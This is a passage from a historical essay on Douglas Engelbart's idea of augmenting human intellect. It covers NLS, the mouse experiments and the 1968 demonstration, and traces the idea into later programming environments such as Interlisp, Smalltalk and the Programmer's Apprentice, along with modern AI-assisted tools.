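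*Toward a more embedded/extended perspective on the cognitive function of gestures* describes an experiment that comes closer to Engelbart's brick, because it made outside information slightly harder to reach. Participants programmed a simulated video recorder. Some could see the information they needed at a glance, while others needed an extra mouse click to reveal it. Those who had to click relied more on memory and made more mistakes. One extra click can therefore change how people work through a task, which is the first step in Engelbart's inference. The later steps, from individual habits to a culture's concepts and language, take far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

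### Carter and Nielsen's essay

Interest in the neo-Whorfian hypothesis revived among people who design software. In August 2015 the physicist Michael Nielsen (2015) led a small discussion of Engelbart's report, and his slides quote the hypothesis. He began with the product of 427 and 784, which is hard to find in one's head but easy with pencil and paper, and remarked that people are used to this without understanding it. He also criticized Engelbart for treating problem solving as a matter of handling information, saying that a deeply committed person with bad tools is often more effective than an uncommitted person with great ones.

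In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) applied Engelbart's idea to machine learning, citing his 1962 report. They contrasted cognitive outsourcing, in which a person hands a problem to a computer and receives an answer, with cognitive transformation, in which a person absorbs new operations and representations from the computer and then thinks with them. An experienced Photoshop user, for example, can plan in terms of layers and clone stamps, which nobody could do before such image editors existed.

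Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter, 64 pixels on a side, contains 4,096 values. James Wexler had trained a neural network on more than 50,000 fonts so that it could produce the whole image from only 40 numbers. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the 40 numbers for a set of bold fonts, does the same for a set of regular ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a little of this difference to the numbers for any other font makes it bolder:

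new font = old font + *k* × (average of bold fonts − average of regular fonts)

The value of *k* sets the boldness. A simple program that thickened every line would soon fill the hole in a capital A. The network instead lowered the crossbar and kept the hole open, as professional designers do, though no one had programmed it to. The results were crude even for 2017, with rough edges and a capital Q that often lost its tail.

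Carter and Nielsen wrote that the tool makes the designers' principle "available to the user". In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, a reply to a draft of the essay, the interface designer Bret Victor (2017) asked whether the user receives the principle or only the bolded font. In his view, a tool augments intelligence only if it helps the person understand the subject better, and a tool that does the understanding for people may weaken them.

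Victor had identified the main gap in the example, which is that a person can drag a slider and learn nothing about type. That person has gained little by Engelbart's standard too, because his definition of augmentation includes understanding. Carter and Nielsen reported no test of what users learned. They acknowledged that the principle was "merely implicit in the model" and that a better interface would show it explicitly.

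The diagrams that Richard Feynman introduced in the 1940s for the interaction of light and matter are a stronger historical example of Engelbart's symbol structuring. They were mathematically equivalent to the algebra of his rivals. Other physicists at first found the algebra easier to follow, but later came to see the diagrams as more powerful. The diagrams gave the profession a better form for the same concepts, without the need for a computer.

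The essay ends with a larger version of Engelbart's cycle, in which AI helps people invent new ways of thinking, and these help people build better AI. Carter and Nielsen called this version "extremely speculative". They also thought that growth in human thinking would be worthwhile even if machines surpassed people at every task.

### What came of the idea

The post *Cognitive Artifacts* links the essay to a distinction between tools that compete with human thought and tools that complement it. A person can internalize a complementary tool, such as the abacus, and then think better even when the tool is absent. Chess provides some evidence that people can learn from an AI system in this way. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing against itself. They showed four top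 grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. The study shows that some of the world's best players can learn new concepts from a model, but not that doing so changed how they played.

Adding one fixed difference, as the font tool does, has lasted as a technique, although Carter and Nielsen doubted it would. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, describe researchers using much the same arithmetic on the internal numbers of language models, where a direction can correspond to a sentiment, a political belief or a refusal to answer. Carter and Nielsen were partly right, though, because the method works inconsistently on unfamiliar material and can affect unrelated behavior.

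Huang and colleagues want people to inspect and adjust these internal numbers instead of only writing requests and reading replies. They classified eleven existing interfaces, only three of which were for ordinary users. One of these, TalkTuner, shows people what a chatbot has inferred about their demographics and lets them change it. The proposal closely resembles Carter and Nielsen's, but its reference list includes neither their essay nor Engelbart's report, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

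Other designers have focused on the order in which a person and an AI system work on a problem. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), from a workshop on tools for thought, recommends helping people reason forward toward a solution. Someone who starts from a finished AI answer must reason backward and is more likely to rely on that answer too much. The forward approach suits people who are new to a task, face complex decisions or want to learn.

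## The working system Engelbart's laboratory built

Engelbart's group at SRI, which became known as the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), tried out his ideas about augmentation on itself. Its members built NLS, the oN-Line System, and used it for their daily work, including programming NLS.

Engelbart and William English, the laboratory's lead engineer, called their approach "strongly empirical" in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968). They wanted to give each member a display almost full time, then keep improving both the system and the group's ways of using it. Engelbart, English and Rulifson had explained in *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967) that they were looking for the most value skilled users could get from computers, and would reduce costs only as far as their own experiments required.

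The people who designed NLS also judged whether it helped them think, and Engelbart and English described no comparison group. Their work could show that such a system was feasible and that a team could use it for everyday work, but not that the team solved harder problems because of it.

### Sponsors and equipment

Engelbart had trouble finding money at first. In his 1986 talk, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, he recalled that one agency turned him down because it doubted he could staff the project in Palo Alto, so far from the centers of computer expertise. Licklider, who took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in late 1962, was funding him by early 1963. But Licklider asked the group to work over a data link to a shared computer in Santa Monica, and the first year produced little. Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA headquarters,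 then provided the money that kept the program going.

By 1968 the laboratory's main sponsors were ARPA, NASA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. The laboratory had an SDS 940, a time-sharing computer with about 65,000 words of fast memory, or a little under 200 kilobytes. A disk held another 96 million characters. The computer served twelve workstations, ten of them normally in staff offices.

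Each workstation had a typewriter keyboard, a mouse, a five-key handset called the keyset, and a television monitor. The computer drew pictures on five-inch tubes in a central room, where a television camera pointed at each tube and sent the image to a workstation. The tube, camera and monitor together cost about $5,500 per workstation. According to *NLS/Augment*, a chapter from a history of hypertext and graphical interfaces, the 17-inch computer displays in the original plan would have cost $15,000 to $20,000 each. Because the pictures passed through cameras, users could also swap light and dark with a switch, and they preferred dark letters on a light background.

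### Editing a document

NLS stored text as a hierarchy of statements. A statement could be a heading, a sentence or a paragraph. Each one had a number showing its place in the outline, so statement 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. A statement could also have a name, which the writer put in parentheses at its beginning. Other statements could refer to it by number or by name, but the name was safer because numbers changed whenever someone rearranged the outline.

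The keyset had five piano-like keys, which the user pressed singly or together. Each key stood for a binary digit. The thumb counted as 1, the index finger as 2, the middle finger as 4, the ring finger as 8 and the little finger as 16, and the total gave the letter's position in the alphabet. The user typed D, the fourth letter, with the middle finger alone, and W, the twenty-third, by pressing every key except the ring finger's, because 16 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 23.

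Suppose a member of the group is revising a long report and wants to fix a passage about computer memory. With the commands that Engelbart and English describe, the work might go like this:

1. The user asks for one level of the outline and one line of each statement. The screen now shows only the first lines of the main headings, like a table of contents.
2. One of the visible statements contains the reference "see (Memory)". The user points to the name with the mouse and asks to go there, and the display starts again from the statement called Memory.
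3. The section is long, so the user asks to see only the statements in which the word "memory" occurs within four words of "allocation". The user can write this condition anywhere in the file as ordinary text, and NLS turns it into a small program that filters the view.
4. The user spots an unnecessary word. The left hand enters D and W on the keyset, for Delete Word, and the command appears at the top of the screen. The tracking mark changes from a plus sign to an arrow, which means that it is time to point. The right hand moves the mouse to any letter of the word, NLS underlines what it takes to be the selection, and the user presses a key to accept. The word disappears.
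5. The passage belongs in another chapter. The user gives the command Move Branch, where a branch is a statement together with everything below it in the outline, so all its subsections move too.

Step 4 would take much the same time in a modern word processor. The first three steps are closer to the changeable views that Engelbart had proposed in 1962. Readers could do something similar on paper with scissors and a stapler, but Engelbart and English pointed out that people rarely bother to do so just to study a document. A skilled NLS user might change the level and line settings several times in as many seconds.

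The example includes all four augmentation means. The mouse and keyset are artifacts, the two-letter commands are a language, the rules for structuring text are a methodology, and people need training to make much use of any of them. Engelbart and English reported that people at first disliked reading text broken into numbered statements, then came to prefer it. They considered this "fairly universal", though their evidence was their own experience.

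The gain in writing was easier to see. Engelbart and colleagues produced their entire 1967 report with these techniques. Once a word was in the computer, nobody retyped it for later drafts or the final copy for printing. The imaginary writing machine of 1962 was meant to make this possible. The trade magazine *Electronics* (1969) reported that a user could change a file "far faster than an observer looking over his shoulder can follow".

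### Choosing a pointing device

The mouse came out of an experiment that NASA paid for. Engelbart had sketched the idea in a notebook in 1961, and English built the first one in 1964 from a block of wood with two wheels set at right angles underneath. One wheel measured movement up and down, and the other side to side. The group wanted to know how the mouse compared with the devices people already used to point at a screen.

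English, Engelbart and Berman (1967), in *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, published the results. According to York University's *Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides that describes this as the first user study in human-computer interaction, there were 13 participants and six methods of pointing:

- the mouse
- a light pen, which the user held up to the screen
- the Grafacon, a commercial graphics tablet
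- a joystick whose position set the position of the cursor
- a joystick whose position set the cursor's speed
- a lever under the desk that the user moved with one knee

Participants selected text on a display while a computer recorded their speed and accuracy. The group included the time spent correcting wrong selections in each device's score. It also measured how long people took to switch from pointing with one hand to typing with both.

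In a later recollection that appears in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, Engelbart said the mouse "won in every category", with faster selections and fewer mistakes. Card, English and Burr (1978), who later compared pointing devices at Xerox, also summarized the 1967 study as finding the mouse fastest. But English and colleagues were more careful in their abstract at the time, writing that the choice "does not hinge on the inherent differences" in speed and accuracy between devices. They wrote that it depended more on what else the hand had to do and how easily it could reach the device and take control of it.

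The abstract is the better guide, partly because it agrees with Engelbart's own explanation. In a 1973 conference paper that the Doug Engelbart Institute has put online, he attributed the result to "small factors". A mouse stays where it is when users let go to type or move a paper, and they can find it again without fumbling. A light pen has to be picked up and put down each time, and holding it up is tiring. The mouse also lets people shift their posture and needs no special surface. Engelbart had watched people run it over and around papers, pens and coffee cups.

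The mouse won in a particular kind of work, where people switched constantly between pointing and typing for hours. After the tests, the group left all the devices connected for some months and let people use whichever they liked, and everyone chose the mouse. These people worked with the mouse's inventors, but they also had to edit text with it every day.

### The demonstration of December 9, 1968

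Visitors to the laboratory had shown less interest than Engelbart expected, so he applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. The demonstration was an expensive use of research money, and by his account his sponsors' attitude amounted to "Don't tell me!" He sat on stage at a console made by the furniture company Herman Miller, in front of a 20-foot screen and an audience of about a thousand. The computer was about 30 miles away in Menlo Park. Two microwave links carried the pictures to San Francisco, and a telephone line carried his keystrokes and mouse movements back to the computer. About 17 people helped.

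The session lasted 90 minutes. Engelbart made a shopping list and sorted it into categories to show how NLS structured ideas. A colleague in Menlo Park moved a mouse while the audience watched both the mouse and the cursor. Jeff Rulifson explained the software from the laboratory, his face faintly visible behind the code. A second camera showed his left hand working the keyset, apparently without thinking about it. Toward the end, Bill Paxton's face appeared in a hole in the display while he and Engelbart took turns controlling the screen.

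By Engelbart's own chronology, his group began designing windows after the 1968 conference and added them when NLS moved to a new computer. Some accounts slightly overstate what he demonstrated there. SRI's *The computer mouse and interactive computing*, for example, lists "multiple windows with flexible view control" among the things he showed. In 1968 a user could hold chosen statements in the upper part of the screen while moving through the rest of the file below. The split screens in the demonstration came from mixing television pictures. The rest was NLS as the group ordinarily used it, and Engelbart stressed that they had built no special features for the show.

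The audience gave Engelbart a standing ovation. Charles Irby, an engineer who had come without knowing what to expect, tracked down Bill English afterward and talked his way into a job. Engelbart thought everyone would now start augmenting, but "it didn't happen," he recalled.

### The dispute over training

Part of the trouble was that hardly anyone in the audience could have sat down and used the system they had just seen. NLS gained a reputation for demanding too much of its users, and people usually mention the keyset first. *NLS/Augment* calls it "a high threshold for the average user", because the codes were arbitrary and the same chord could mean different things in different modes. Members of ARC sometimes signaled letters to each other across the room by holding up the finger positions, which astonished visitors.

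The keyset was quite easy to learn. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *History in Pictures* reports that temporary secretarial workers mastered it in less than two hours. SRI had meant the training as an experiment in computer-aided teaching, but they learned too quickly for the teaching methods to show any difference. Engelbart and English said it took about five hours to gain enough skill to make the keyset worthwhile.

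Besides the letters, a user had to learn the commands, the types of text they applied to, the codes for changing the view and the habit of writing in outline form. In 1973 Engelbart predicted that professionals would use special languages for working with computers, and that mastering one would be an investment "like years of special training".

Researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which opened in 1970, took a different view. Some of Engelbart's staff brought NLS to PARC, and *Designing Interactions*, a book by the designer Bill Moggridge, describes demonstrations there as impressively fast, with a businesslike clatter of keys. But Larry Tesler, who worked on text editors at PARC, insisted that interfaces should be simple and easy to learn. He particularly disliked modes, which in NLS meant that typing the letter D might either begin a command or put a "d" in the text.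 A person who lost track of the mode could do damage. People who edit all day soon learn to avoid that mistake, but occasional users may never do so.

Alan Kay, another PARC researcher, wanted computers that children could use. He later compared Engelbart's system to a violin, which most people do not want to learn.

Engelbart replied that people learn difficult things all the time when the reward is large enough. A tricycle is natural to use and easy to learn, while a bicycle takes a few hours of practice and some bruises, but nobody would choose the tricycle for a long journey. Nobody expects to drive a car without learning to steer, read the signs and find the way. He distrusted the word "natural" because drivers had once found it natural to steer with reins. He imagined trained "pilots" who could guide people who rarely needed such skill through complex information, as a helicopter pilot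 carries passengers.

The argument depends heavily on how often a person uses the tool. If the keyset took five hours to learn and saved three minutes on each day of use, someone who worked at a terminal every day would get the time back after 100 working days, while someone who used one once a week would need almost two years. Engelbart was designing for daily users and most companies wanted to sell to occasional ones, so both sides could be right about their own users.

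Engelbart's comparison of NLS to a bicycle obscures a weakness in his position. Anyone can see that a bicycle is faster than a tricycle, but a buyer could not easily see that NLS would lead to better thinking, and had to pay for training before finding out. A fair test would have compared experienced NLS users with equally experienced users of a simpler editor, on problems that mattered to them. Engelbart offered to lend skeptics a film, which could show how fast someone worked with NLS but not whether they understood anything better. He also conceded that buyers favored systems that were easy to learn, which he blamed on an immature market.

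### How the laboratory declined

After the demonstration, ARC grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976. It became the second site on the ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet, and ran the network's information center. By 1970 ARC had its own electronic mail, which could send whole documents.

Mail went into a permanent archive called the Journal, where any document could link to an exact passage in any other. Engelbart had planned to let people choose whether to record a message, but he decided to record everything because he expected them to save too little. This was probably the laboratory's boldest experiment with the human side of the system. One person could never bring himself to submit a memo because it would be permanent. Another objected so strongly to the policy that he may have left sooner because of it. After a year or so, nearly everyone else used the Journal routinely.

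NASA's support had ended by 1969. ARPA and the Rome center continued to fund the laboratory until 1977, but from 1974 their money went increasingly to developing applications for other organizations, toward goals that other people set. Engelbart wrote that the pursuit of augmentation as he understood it "virtually stopped".

The laboratory also began selling NLS as a service over the network, using a computer run by the company Tymshare. The minimum subscription was $40,000 a year, according to a laboratory memo that the Computer History Museum (2016) has put online. Customers who wanted graphics needed a further terminal costing $10,000 to $15,000, and few saw the need for something they had never had. On principle, the staff gave up their own fast local displays so that they would have to use the same remote service as their customers, and they lost the quick response that had made NLS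 so striking in 1968.

Meanwhile, ARC was losing much of its engineering experience to PARC. English had moved there by 1973, and Irby, Rulifson, Paxton and Bill Duval also went there during the 1970s. They worked on a personal workstation that put many of ARC's ideas into a machine for one user, whereas ARC's members all depended on a shared computer.

ARC also did not fit well into SRI. Most of the institute's researchers worked in small groups that formed for one contract and then broke up, an arrangement Engelbart compared to a farmers' market. He was running a single project that grew for more than a decade and needed its own machines, trainers and customer service. In 1977 SRI decided that the project belonged in a business, took bids and transferred it to Tymshare, which renamed the system AUGMENT and sold it for office automation. The aircraft company McDonnell Douglas acquired Tymshare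 in 1984.

It is difficult to say which of these causes mattered most. Engelbart admitted that he had never understood why it happened, although he thought that SRI, the sponsors, the staff and the customers had all expected different things. He did not think he could blame the market for refusing something it was not ready for. He wrote that the only person he could blame was "that guy at the head of the list", meaning himself.

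### What survived

The mouse's path out of the laboratory is the easiest to trace. Engelbart's staff brought it to PARC, where a rolling ball replaced the two wheels on the version for the Alto, PARC's experimental personal computer. Apple adopted the mouse after Steve Jobs visited PARC. Bob Belleville, another member of ARC, worked on hardware at Xerox and later managed the Macintosh project. Editing directly on a screen spread along a similar path. Links between documents, shared screens and video calls are also common now, but their presence in NLS does not by itself prove that later designers got them from there.

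The keyset survived only among a small group of users, and much of Engelbart's idea of a command language was lost with it. He had calculated that pointing at something on the screen took about as much effort as three to six keyset strokes. A screen rarely offered more than 26 choices, so a single letter could pick any of them, and he thought it wasteful to make people point at on-screen buttons. The industry chose buttons and menus because nobody has to memorize them. Keyboard shortcuts keep a little of his approach for people who want to work faster. The text editor vi still uses "dw" to delete a word, as Engelbart's system did, although that may be a coincidence.

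Training was no longer treated as an equal part of the system, since companies increasingly sold software on the promise that it needed hardly any. Structured text became optional too. Most word processors can show a document as an outline, but they open on a view that looks like a sheet of paper. Engelbart saw that this was useful for producing printed pages, but still called it "a very anemic example" of what his framework promised.

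## From augmenting programmers first to interactive development environments

In the fourth section of his 1962 report, Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first and gave nine reasons.

### Why programmers came first

Several of the reasons concerned running a good experiment. Programmers solved many large, realistic problems on their own, and researchers could set them typical tasks that required little reference material. They already worked with computers, so researchers could use the machines to learn about their habits and needs. Their results were also fairly easy to judge, because few other complex designs are so easy to test by asking, "Does it actually work?"

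The reason that mattered most for later tools was that code is unambiguous. The rules of a programming language determine which arrangements of symbols are allowed and what each one makes the machine do. A computer in 1962 could not have worked out what a memo was about, but it could have found every instruction in a program that changed a particular number. Engelbart knew how much trouble English would cause. In a fictional demonstration in the same report, a researcher called Joe has to add labels to the words of his sentences so that the computer can handle their meaning. His group eventually designs a special language for this purpose, whereas programmers already had one.

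Programming was also demanding intellectual work, so it would properly test the hypothesis that augmentation improves thinking. Successful tools would be useful at once in a field that needed help. Engelbart expected programmers to accept them sooner than others would, because programmers were used to formal methods and most of their employers had to have computers anyway. His ninth reason was that an augmentation laboratory writes programs, so better programming tools would speed up its research.

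Engelbart's reasons have held up unevenly. Teams now write most large programs, so the solitary programmer of 1962 is a poor model of the job. Testing whether a program works is useful, but it doesn't show that the programmer understands the program, and understanding is part of Engelbart's definition of augmentation. His second proposed measure comes closer to testing understanding. It was how quickly someone could pick up a complex existing program, understand it as far as necessary, and then find its flaws or rebuild it.

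Engelbart wanted to give a group of four to six people free rein to improve their own programming. They would begin with simple ways of writing and changing symbols and work up from there. They would focus on the kind of programming "that you find you have to do in your research."

### The aids Engelbart foresaw

In one paragraph of the report, Engelbart suggested what such a group might build. He hedged nearly all of it with "perhaps" and "maybe", but each suggestion has a fairly close match in the software programmers use now.

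| Aid suggested in 1962 | Nearest feature today | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that search other programs to answer questions about them | Commands that list every use of a function or jump to its definition | These commands answer "where" much better than "why" |
| Descriptive cues in the code that do nothing when it runs | Type annotations in Python and comments in a standard format | People read the cues too |
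| Automatic changes to programs that contain such cues | Refactoring commands, which can rename a function everywhere it appears | Most need no special cues |
| Semi-automatic "super-compilers" | AI assistants that turn a request into code | The request can be in ordinary English |

A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a machine can carry out. Engelbart's super-compiler would have helped earlier, before the programmer knew exactly what to ask for. He pictured the programmer and the computer taking turns, "leap-frogging" over the obstacles to an exact specification.

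Engelbart probably overestimated how much programmers would have to mark up their code. A compiler must work out the structure of a program to translate it, and an editor can do the same analysis. The code already contains most of the cues, which makes his point about unambiguous form stronger than he realized.

### Writing NLS inside NLS

By 1968 Engelbart's laboratory was trying to do all its work on line. Engelbart and English wanted the computer to hold their specifications, plans, designs, programs, documentation, memos and scratch notes. The programmers wrote code in the same kind of file the laboratory used for reports, an outline of numbered statements, and moved around in it with the same commands.

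An outline suits code because programs are already nested. A procedure may contain a loop, and the loop contains instructions. When a programmer asked for two levels and one line of each statement, NLS showed the program's overall structure. Asking for all levels brought the details back. Modern editors have a similar feature called code folding. A programmer could also jump from the name of a subroutine, a separate piece of code that does one job, to the code itself. In one example, Engelbart and English kept parts of four related procedures in view at once.

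The programmers also compiled and debugged their code from the display. Their debugger came from a time-sharing system that used Teletypes, which printed everything on paper. The group changed it to show on the screen the last 26 lines that a Teletype would have printed. They called the change trivial and reported a great gain in speed and power.

Engelbart's group put more thought into describing the commands of NLS. At first they drew charts, with a box for each state of the display and lines for whatever the user might do next. But their text-editing tools could not work on a chart, and the computer could not turn one into a program. So they designed the Control Metalanguage, which let them write the same description as an outline. The description of Delete Word, for example, specified what NLS should show and wait for after each of the user's actions. It then named the subroutine that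 finds the beginning and end of the word and the one that deletes the text between them.

A translator turned this outline into the part of NLS that responded to users. To change a command, a programmer could often edit the outline and run the translator again. Engelbart and English expected the outline to serve as the users' documentation as well, and to be completely accurate, because NLS would do exactly what it described. Few later environments have tried, as NLS did, to use one text as the design, the program and the manual.

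NLS still lacked question answering, the first of the aids on Engelbart's list. Engelbart and English thought it would undoubtedly help people study a file, but added, "We do not have this type of service."

### Giving advice to a program

Other researchers were meanwhile building programming tools for their own reasons. Warren Teitelman, a doctoral student at MIT, worked on artificial intelligence and spent most of his effort changing programs whose behavior he could not predict. In his thesis, *PILOT*, Teitelman (1966) explained that large programs became so hard to change that they were "frozen", sometimes before they fully worked. The PILOT system sat between programmers and their programs and made the changes for them. Teitelman wrote it in LISP, a language in which a program is a list that other programs can take apart and rewrite.

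The central idea was advice, an extra instruction that a programmer could attach to a function without changing the function itself. The instruction could run before the function and change its input, run afterward and change its output, or bypass the function entirely.

One of Teitelman's examples used a program by Fischer Black that answered questions by deduction. Given that a dog is smaller than a car and a car is smaller than a house, it could deduce that a dog is smaller than a house. But it could also keep applying the same rule and never finish. Teitelman wanted to see what would happen if it stopped once its main function had called itself more than twice. He typed this condition in a mixture of English and code, referring to a history of the computation that PILOT kept automatically. PILOT translated the condition into LISP and inserted it in the right place. The cutoff might stop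 some deductions that would have succeeded, but Teitelman could now test whether it did.

Teitelman had made this change with only a superficial knowledge of how Black's program worked. That was convenient, but Engelbart's second measure involves a programmer coming to understand somebody else's program, which advice can make unnecessary.

Teitelman wrote that experience with PILOT supported the claim that such systems let programmers solve harder problems, but that experience was largely his own, with a system he had designed around his own habits. Users could also give PILOT advice about itself and so gradually develop a private language for talking to it. This is one of the closest parallels between the two projects, because Engelbart's framework treats language as one of the four means of augmentation.

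The parallel does not seem to come from Engelbart. The full title of the thesis calls PILOT a step toward "man-computer symbiosis", and its second chapter credits Licklider with the term. Its 51-entry bibliography lists four works that Licklider wrote or co-wrote and none by Engelbart. The name PILOT also refers partly to symbiosis, since pilot fish live alongside sharks.

### Automatic correction and undo

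Teitelman moved to Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and spent the following years building an environment around the company's version of LISP. In 1972 he and his colleague Daniel Bobrow left for Xerox PARC, and the two sites renamed the system Interlisp.

In *Automated programmering* (1972), Teitelman distinguished his environment from "automated programming", which aimed at systems that write programs. His system would instead take over chores such as fixing small errors, repeating tests and reversing changes. The programmer typed requests to the programmer's assistant, a usually unnoticed intermediary that recorded each request and its result in a history list.

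One part of the assistant, called DWIM for "Do What I Mean", corrected mistakes. Teitelman gives the example of a programmer who defines a function called FACT to calculate factorials, but types DEFIN instead of DEFINE. LISP has no function called DEFIN, but instead of stopping with an error, the system compares the word with likely candidates, prints "=DEFINE" to tell the programmer what it has done, and carries on. When the programmer tests the new function and types FATC, DWIM changes that to FACT. The definition also contains NN where it should say N. This mistake is inside a program, so DWIM proposes the correction and waits for approval. If the programmer doesn't respond within a set time, it makes the correction and continues the calculation.

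Teitelman recalled in his 2008 memoir, *History of Interlisp*, that the idea for DWIM came to him one night while he was using a teletype with sticking keys. He realized that any competent LISP programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he meant despite the doubled letters. He had disliked systems that stopped at such errors ever since an earlier computer reported that he had misspelled a word and then would not continue, although it had evidently identified the word he wanted. He admits that some people reviled DWIM.

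The history list also let programmers undo operations. Suppose a programmer removes a piece of information from every member of the list ELTS, then realizes they meant the list ELEMENTS. In most systems of the time, the information was gone unless the programmer had saved a copy. With the assistant, the programmer can type UNDO to restore it, then "USE ELEMENTS FOR ELTS" to repeat the original request on the right list.

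Each operation that could be undone first saved the old contents of whatever it was about to change, so the programmer could undo one early mistake and keep all the useful work done since. Most editors still cannot do this. Saving took some time, so a programmer could choose a version of an operation that skipped this step when speed mattered more.

Teitelman also defended DWIM by pointing to undo. If DWIM guessed wrong, he argued, the programmer could reverse the correction, and would have had to deal with the original error anyway. This argument is reasonable as long as the programmer reads the message and notices the bad guess.

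Teitelman thought the main benefit was mental, because a programmer may already be thinking several steps ahead when the system rejects a misspelled request, and going back to retype it interrupts that train of thought. Engelbart's view that people spend some of their limited attention on managing their work leads to the same conclusion. But Teitelman's evidence that the assistant raised productivity was slight. He collected statistics from 11 sessions by eight users, seven of whom did not know that anyone would see the statistics. He counted requests, corrections and saved changes, which show that people used the tools but not that they wrote better programs.

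Larry Masinter later built Masterscope, which gave Interlisp the aid that NLS had lacked. It analyzed a large program and stored the relationships among its parts. A programmer could ask "WHO CALLS FOO" and get a list of the functions that used the function FOO. Teitelman considered it invaluable once teams rather than individuals were writing LISP programs.

The 1972 paper on the assistant has only three references, all to work by Teitelman or his colleagues, so Licklider's influence appears only indirectly, through PILOT. Engelbart's influence is clear five years later. In *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant*, Teitelman (1977) added windows, menus and a mouse to Interlisp, and he traced the mouse to NLS. He credited overlapping windows to Smalltalk, and the idea of following several tasks on one screen to Dan Swinehart. The mouse let a programmer point at anything already on the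 screen and treat it as typed input. For example, when a definition failed because of a missing parenthesis, the programmer could insert it in the old text and resubmit the text.

### Smalltalk and its debts

Smalltalk was a programming language and environment that Alan Kay, Dan Ingalls, Adele Goldberg and others developed at PARC during the 1970s. Everything in it was an object, a bundle of data and the procedures for using that data. Objects interacted only by sending each other messages. To move a window, for example, a program sent the window a message, and the program's code did not depend on how the window stored its position.

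The windows, the editor and the debugger were also objects, so programmers could examine and change their tools in the same way as their own programs. In the Smalltalk that Xerox released in 1980, a window called a browser listed the kinds of objects and the procedures belonging to each. A programmer could edit and compile a single procedure without restarting anything. If a program failed, the debugger showed where it had stopped, and the programmer could fix the faulty procedure and let the program continue.

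Kay's account is the best evidence that Engelbart directly influenced a programming environment. Engelbart visited the University of Utah in early 1967 with his own film projector to show what NLS could do. Kay was a graduate student there, helping to design a small personal computer called the FLEX machine. In *The Early History Of Smalltalk*, Kay writes that he "immediately adopted many of the ideas" for the machine. He calls Engelbart one of the fathers of what Kay had begun to call personal computing. He also says that the community around him was full of talk of human-computer symbiosis, Licklider's phrase.

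Kay owed Engelbart a good deal for his picture of what a person might do at a computer, but much less for the structure of Smalltalk. By his own account, most of his later ideas had their roots in Simula, a Norwegian language he had been given with nearly incomprehensible documentation. He and another student unrolled 80 feet of program listing down a hallway and crawled over it, shouting out what they discovered. Kay had just read about Sketchpad, a drawing program by Ivan Sutherland, and noticed that both systems made many individual copies from one master description. He warned that dividing the credit accurately among so many people was "intractably difficult".

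Parts of the Smalltalk environment also went against Engelbart's preferences, including his use of modes. Tesler (1981) began *The Smalltalk Environment* by describing a T-shirt on which a ring of barbed wire represented the feeling of being trapped in a mode.

Dates alone are poor evidence that one window system influenced another. Myers (1998) lists tiled windows in NLS in 1968, then in two systems of 1974, followed by overlapping windows in Smalltalk and Interlisp, but Engelbart's own chronology puts the first NLS windows after 1968. Smalltalk's influence on Interlisp has much better support, because Teitelman remembered watching Ingalls show Smalltalk's windows at a weekly PARC meeting in 1976 and beginning at once to think about how to provide them in Interlisp.

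### An apprentice that knows about programming

DWIM could fix a spelling mistake without information about a program's purpose, but researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wanted a tool that used such information. *Understanding LISP Programs* (Rich and Shrobe, 1974) proposed connecting code with its comments and the programmer's intentions by relating all three to a store of knowledge about programming techniques. Rich and Shrobe planned a prototype that would answer questions about simple LISP programs and find their bugs.

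This kind of knowledge would let a tool recognize that several lines of code perform, for instance, a search through a list. If a comment described the code as finding the largest number but the loop stopped at the first positive one, the tool could point out the conflict. A spelling corrector could not detect this, because every word is spelled correctly.

In *Overview of the Programmer's Apprentice*, Rich and colleagues described a programming assistant midway between an aid to better working methods and an automatic programming system. The programmer would do the difficult parts of design, while the apprentice kept track of details and acted as a "junior partner and critic". An early version, KBEmacs, added some knowledge of programming to the text editor Emacs.

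The division of labor in the Programmer's Apprentice project resembles Engelbart's architect and clerk, but the project had a different aim. Waters explained in *KBEmacs* that the project was trying to duplicate human problem solving, and settled on an assistant because fully duplicating an expert programmer would take a long time. Rich and Waters (1987) wrote in *The Programmer's Apprentice Project* that they wanted to "automate the programming process". Their assistant was a step toward automation, whereas Engelbart wanted people to understand more.

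In their 1974 proposal, the researchers said they were extending work by their colleagues Gerald Sussman, Ira Goldstein and Carl Hewitt. A much later paper, *Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again*, lists Terry Winograd, Hewitt and Sussman among its inspirations. Neither document names Engelbart or Licklider as an influence. The later paper also concedes that the assistant was not practical when first proposed.

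### Editors that analyze code as it is typed

The approach that spread most widely needed much less knowledge than the Apprentice. An editor can run the first stages of a compiler while the programmer types. It divides the text into grammatical parts, such as expressions and function calls, and records where each name is defined and what kind of thing it refers to. After each change, it reanalyzes the affected parts.

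The editor can use this information to underline a name that refers to nothing. If a programmer types the name of a customer record followed by a period, it can list the items in that record. It can also find every use of a name or change them all at once. The Cornell Program Synthesizer, an editor of the early 1980s, had programmers fill in templates for each kind of statement, which prevented many grammatical mistakes. Later editors let people type freely and accept code that is temporarily incomplete.

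Editors that underline misspellings do much the same job as DWIM did, though they usually wait for the programmer to accept a correction. They also come close to providing the first three aids in Engelbart's paragraph. But their main techniques came from compilers, and anyone who had a compiler and a screen had good reason to combine them, so a resemblance to the 1962 list is weak evidence that a designer had read it.

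### From "interactive" to "integrated"

In the 1960s, the word "interactive" distinguished these systems from batch processing, in which Teitelman remembered waiting until the next day for his output if he was unlucky. In 1969 he still described his work as part of the "interactive BBN LISP system" in the summary of *Toward a Programming Laboratory*.

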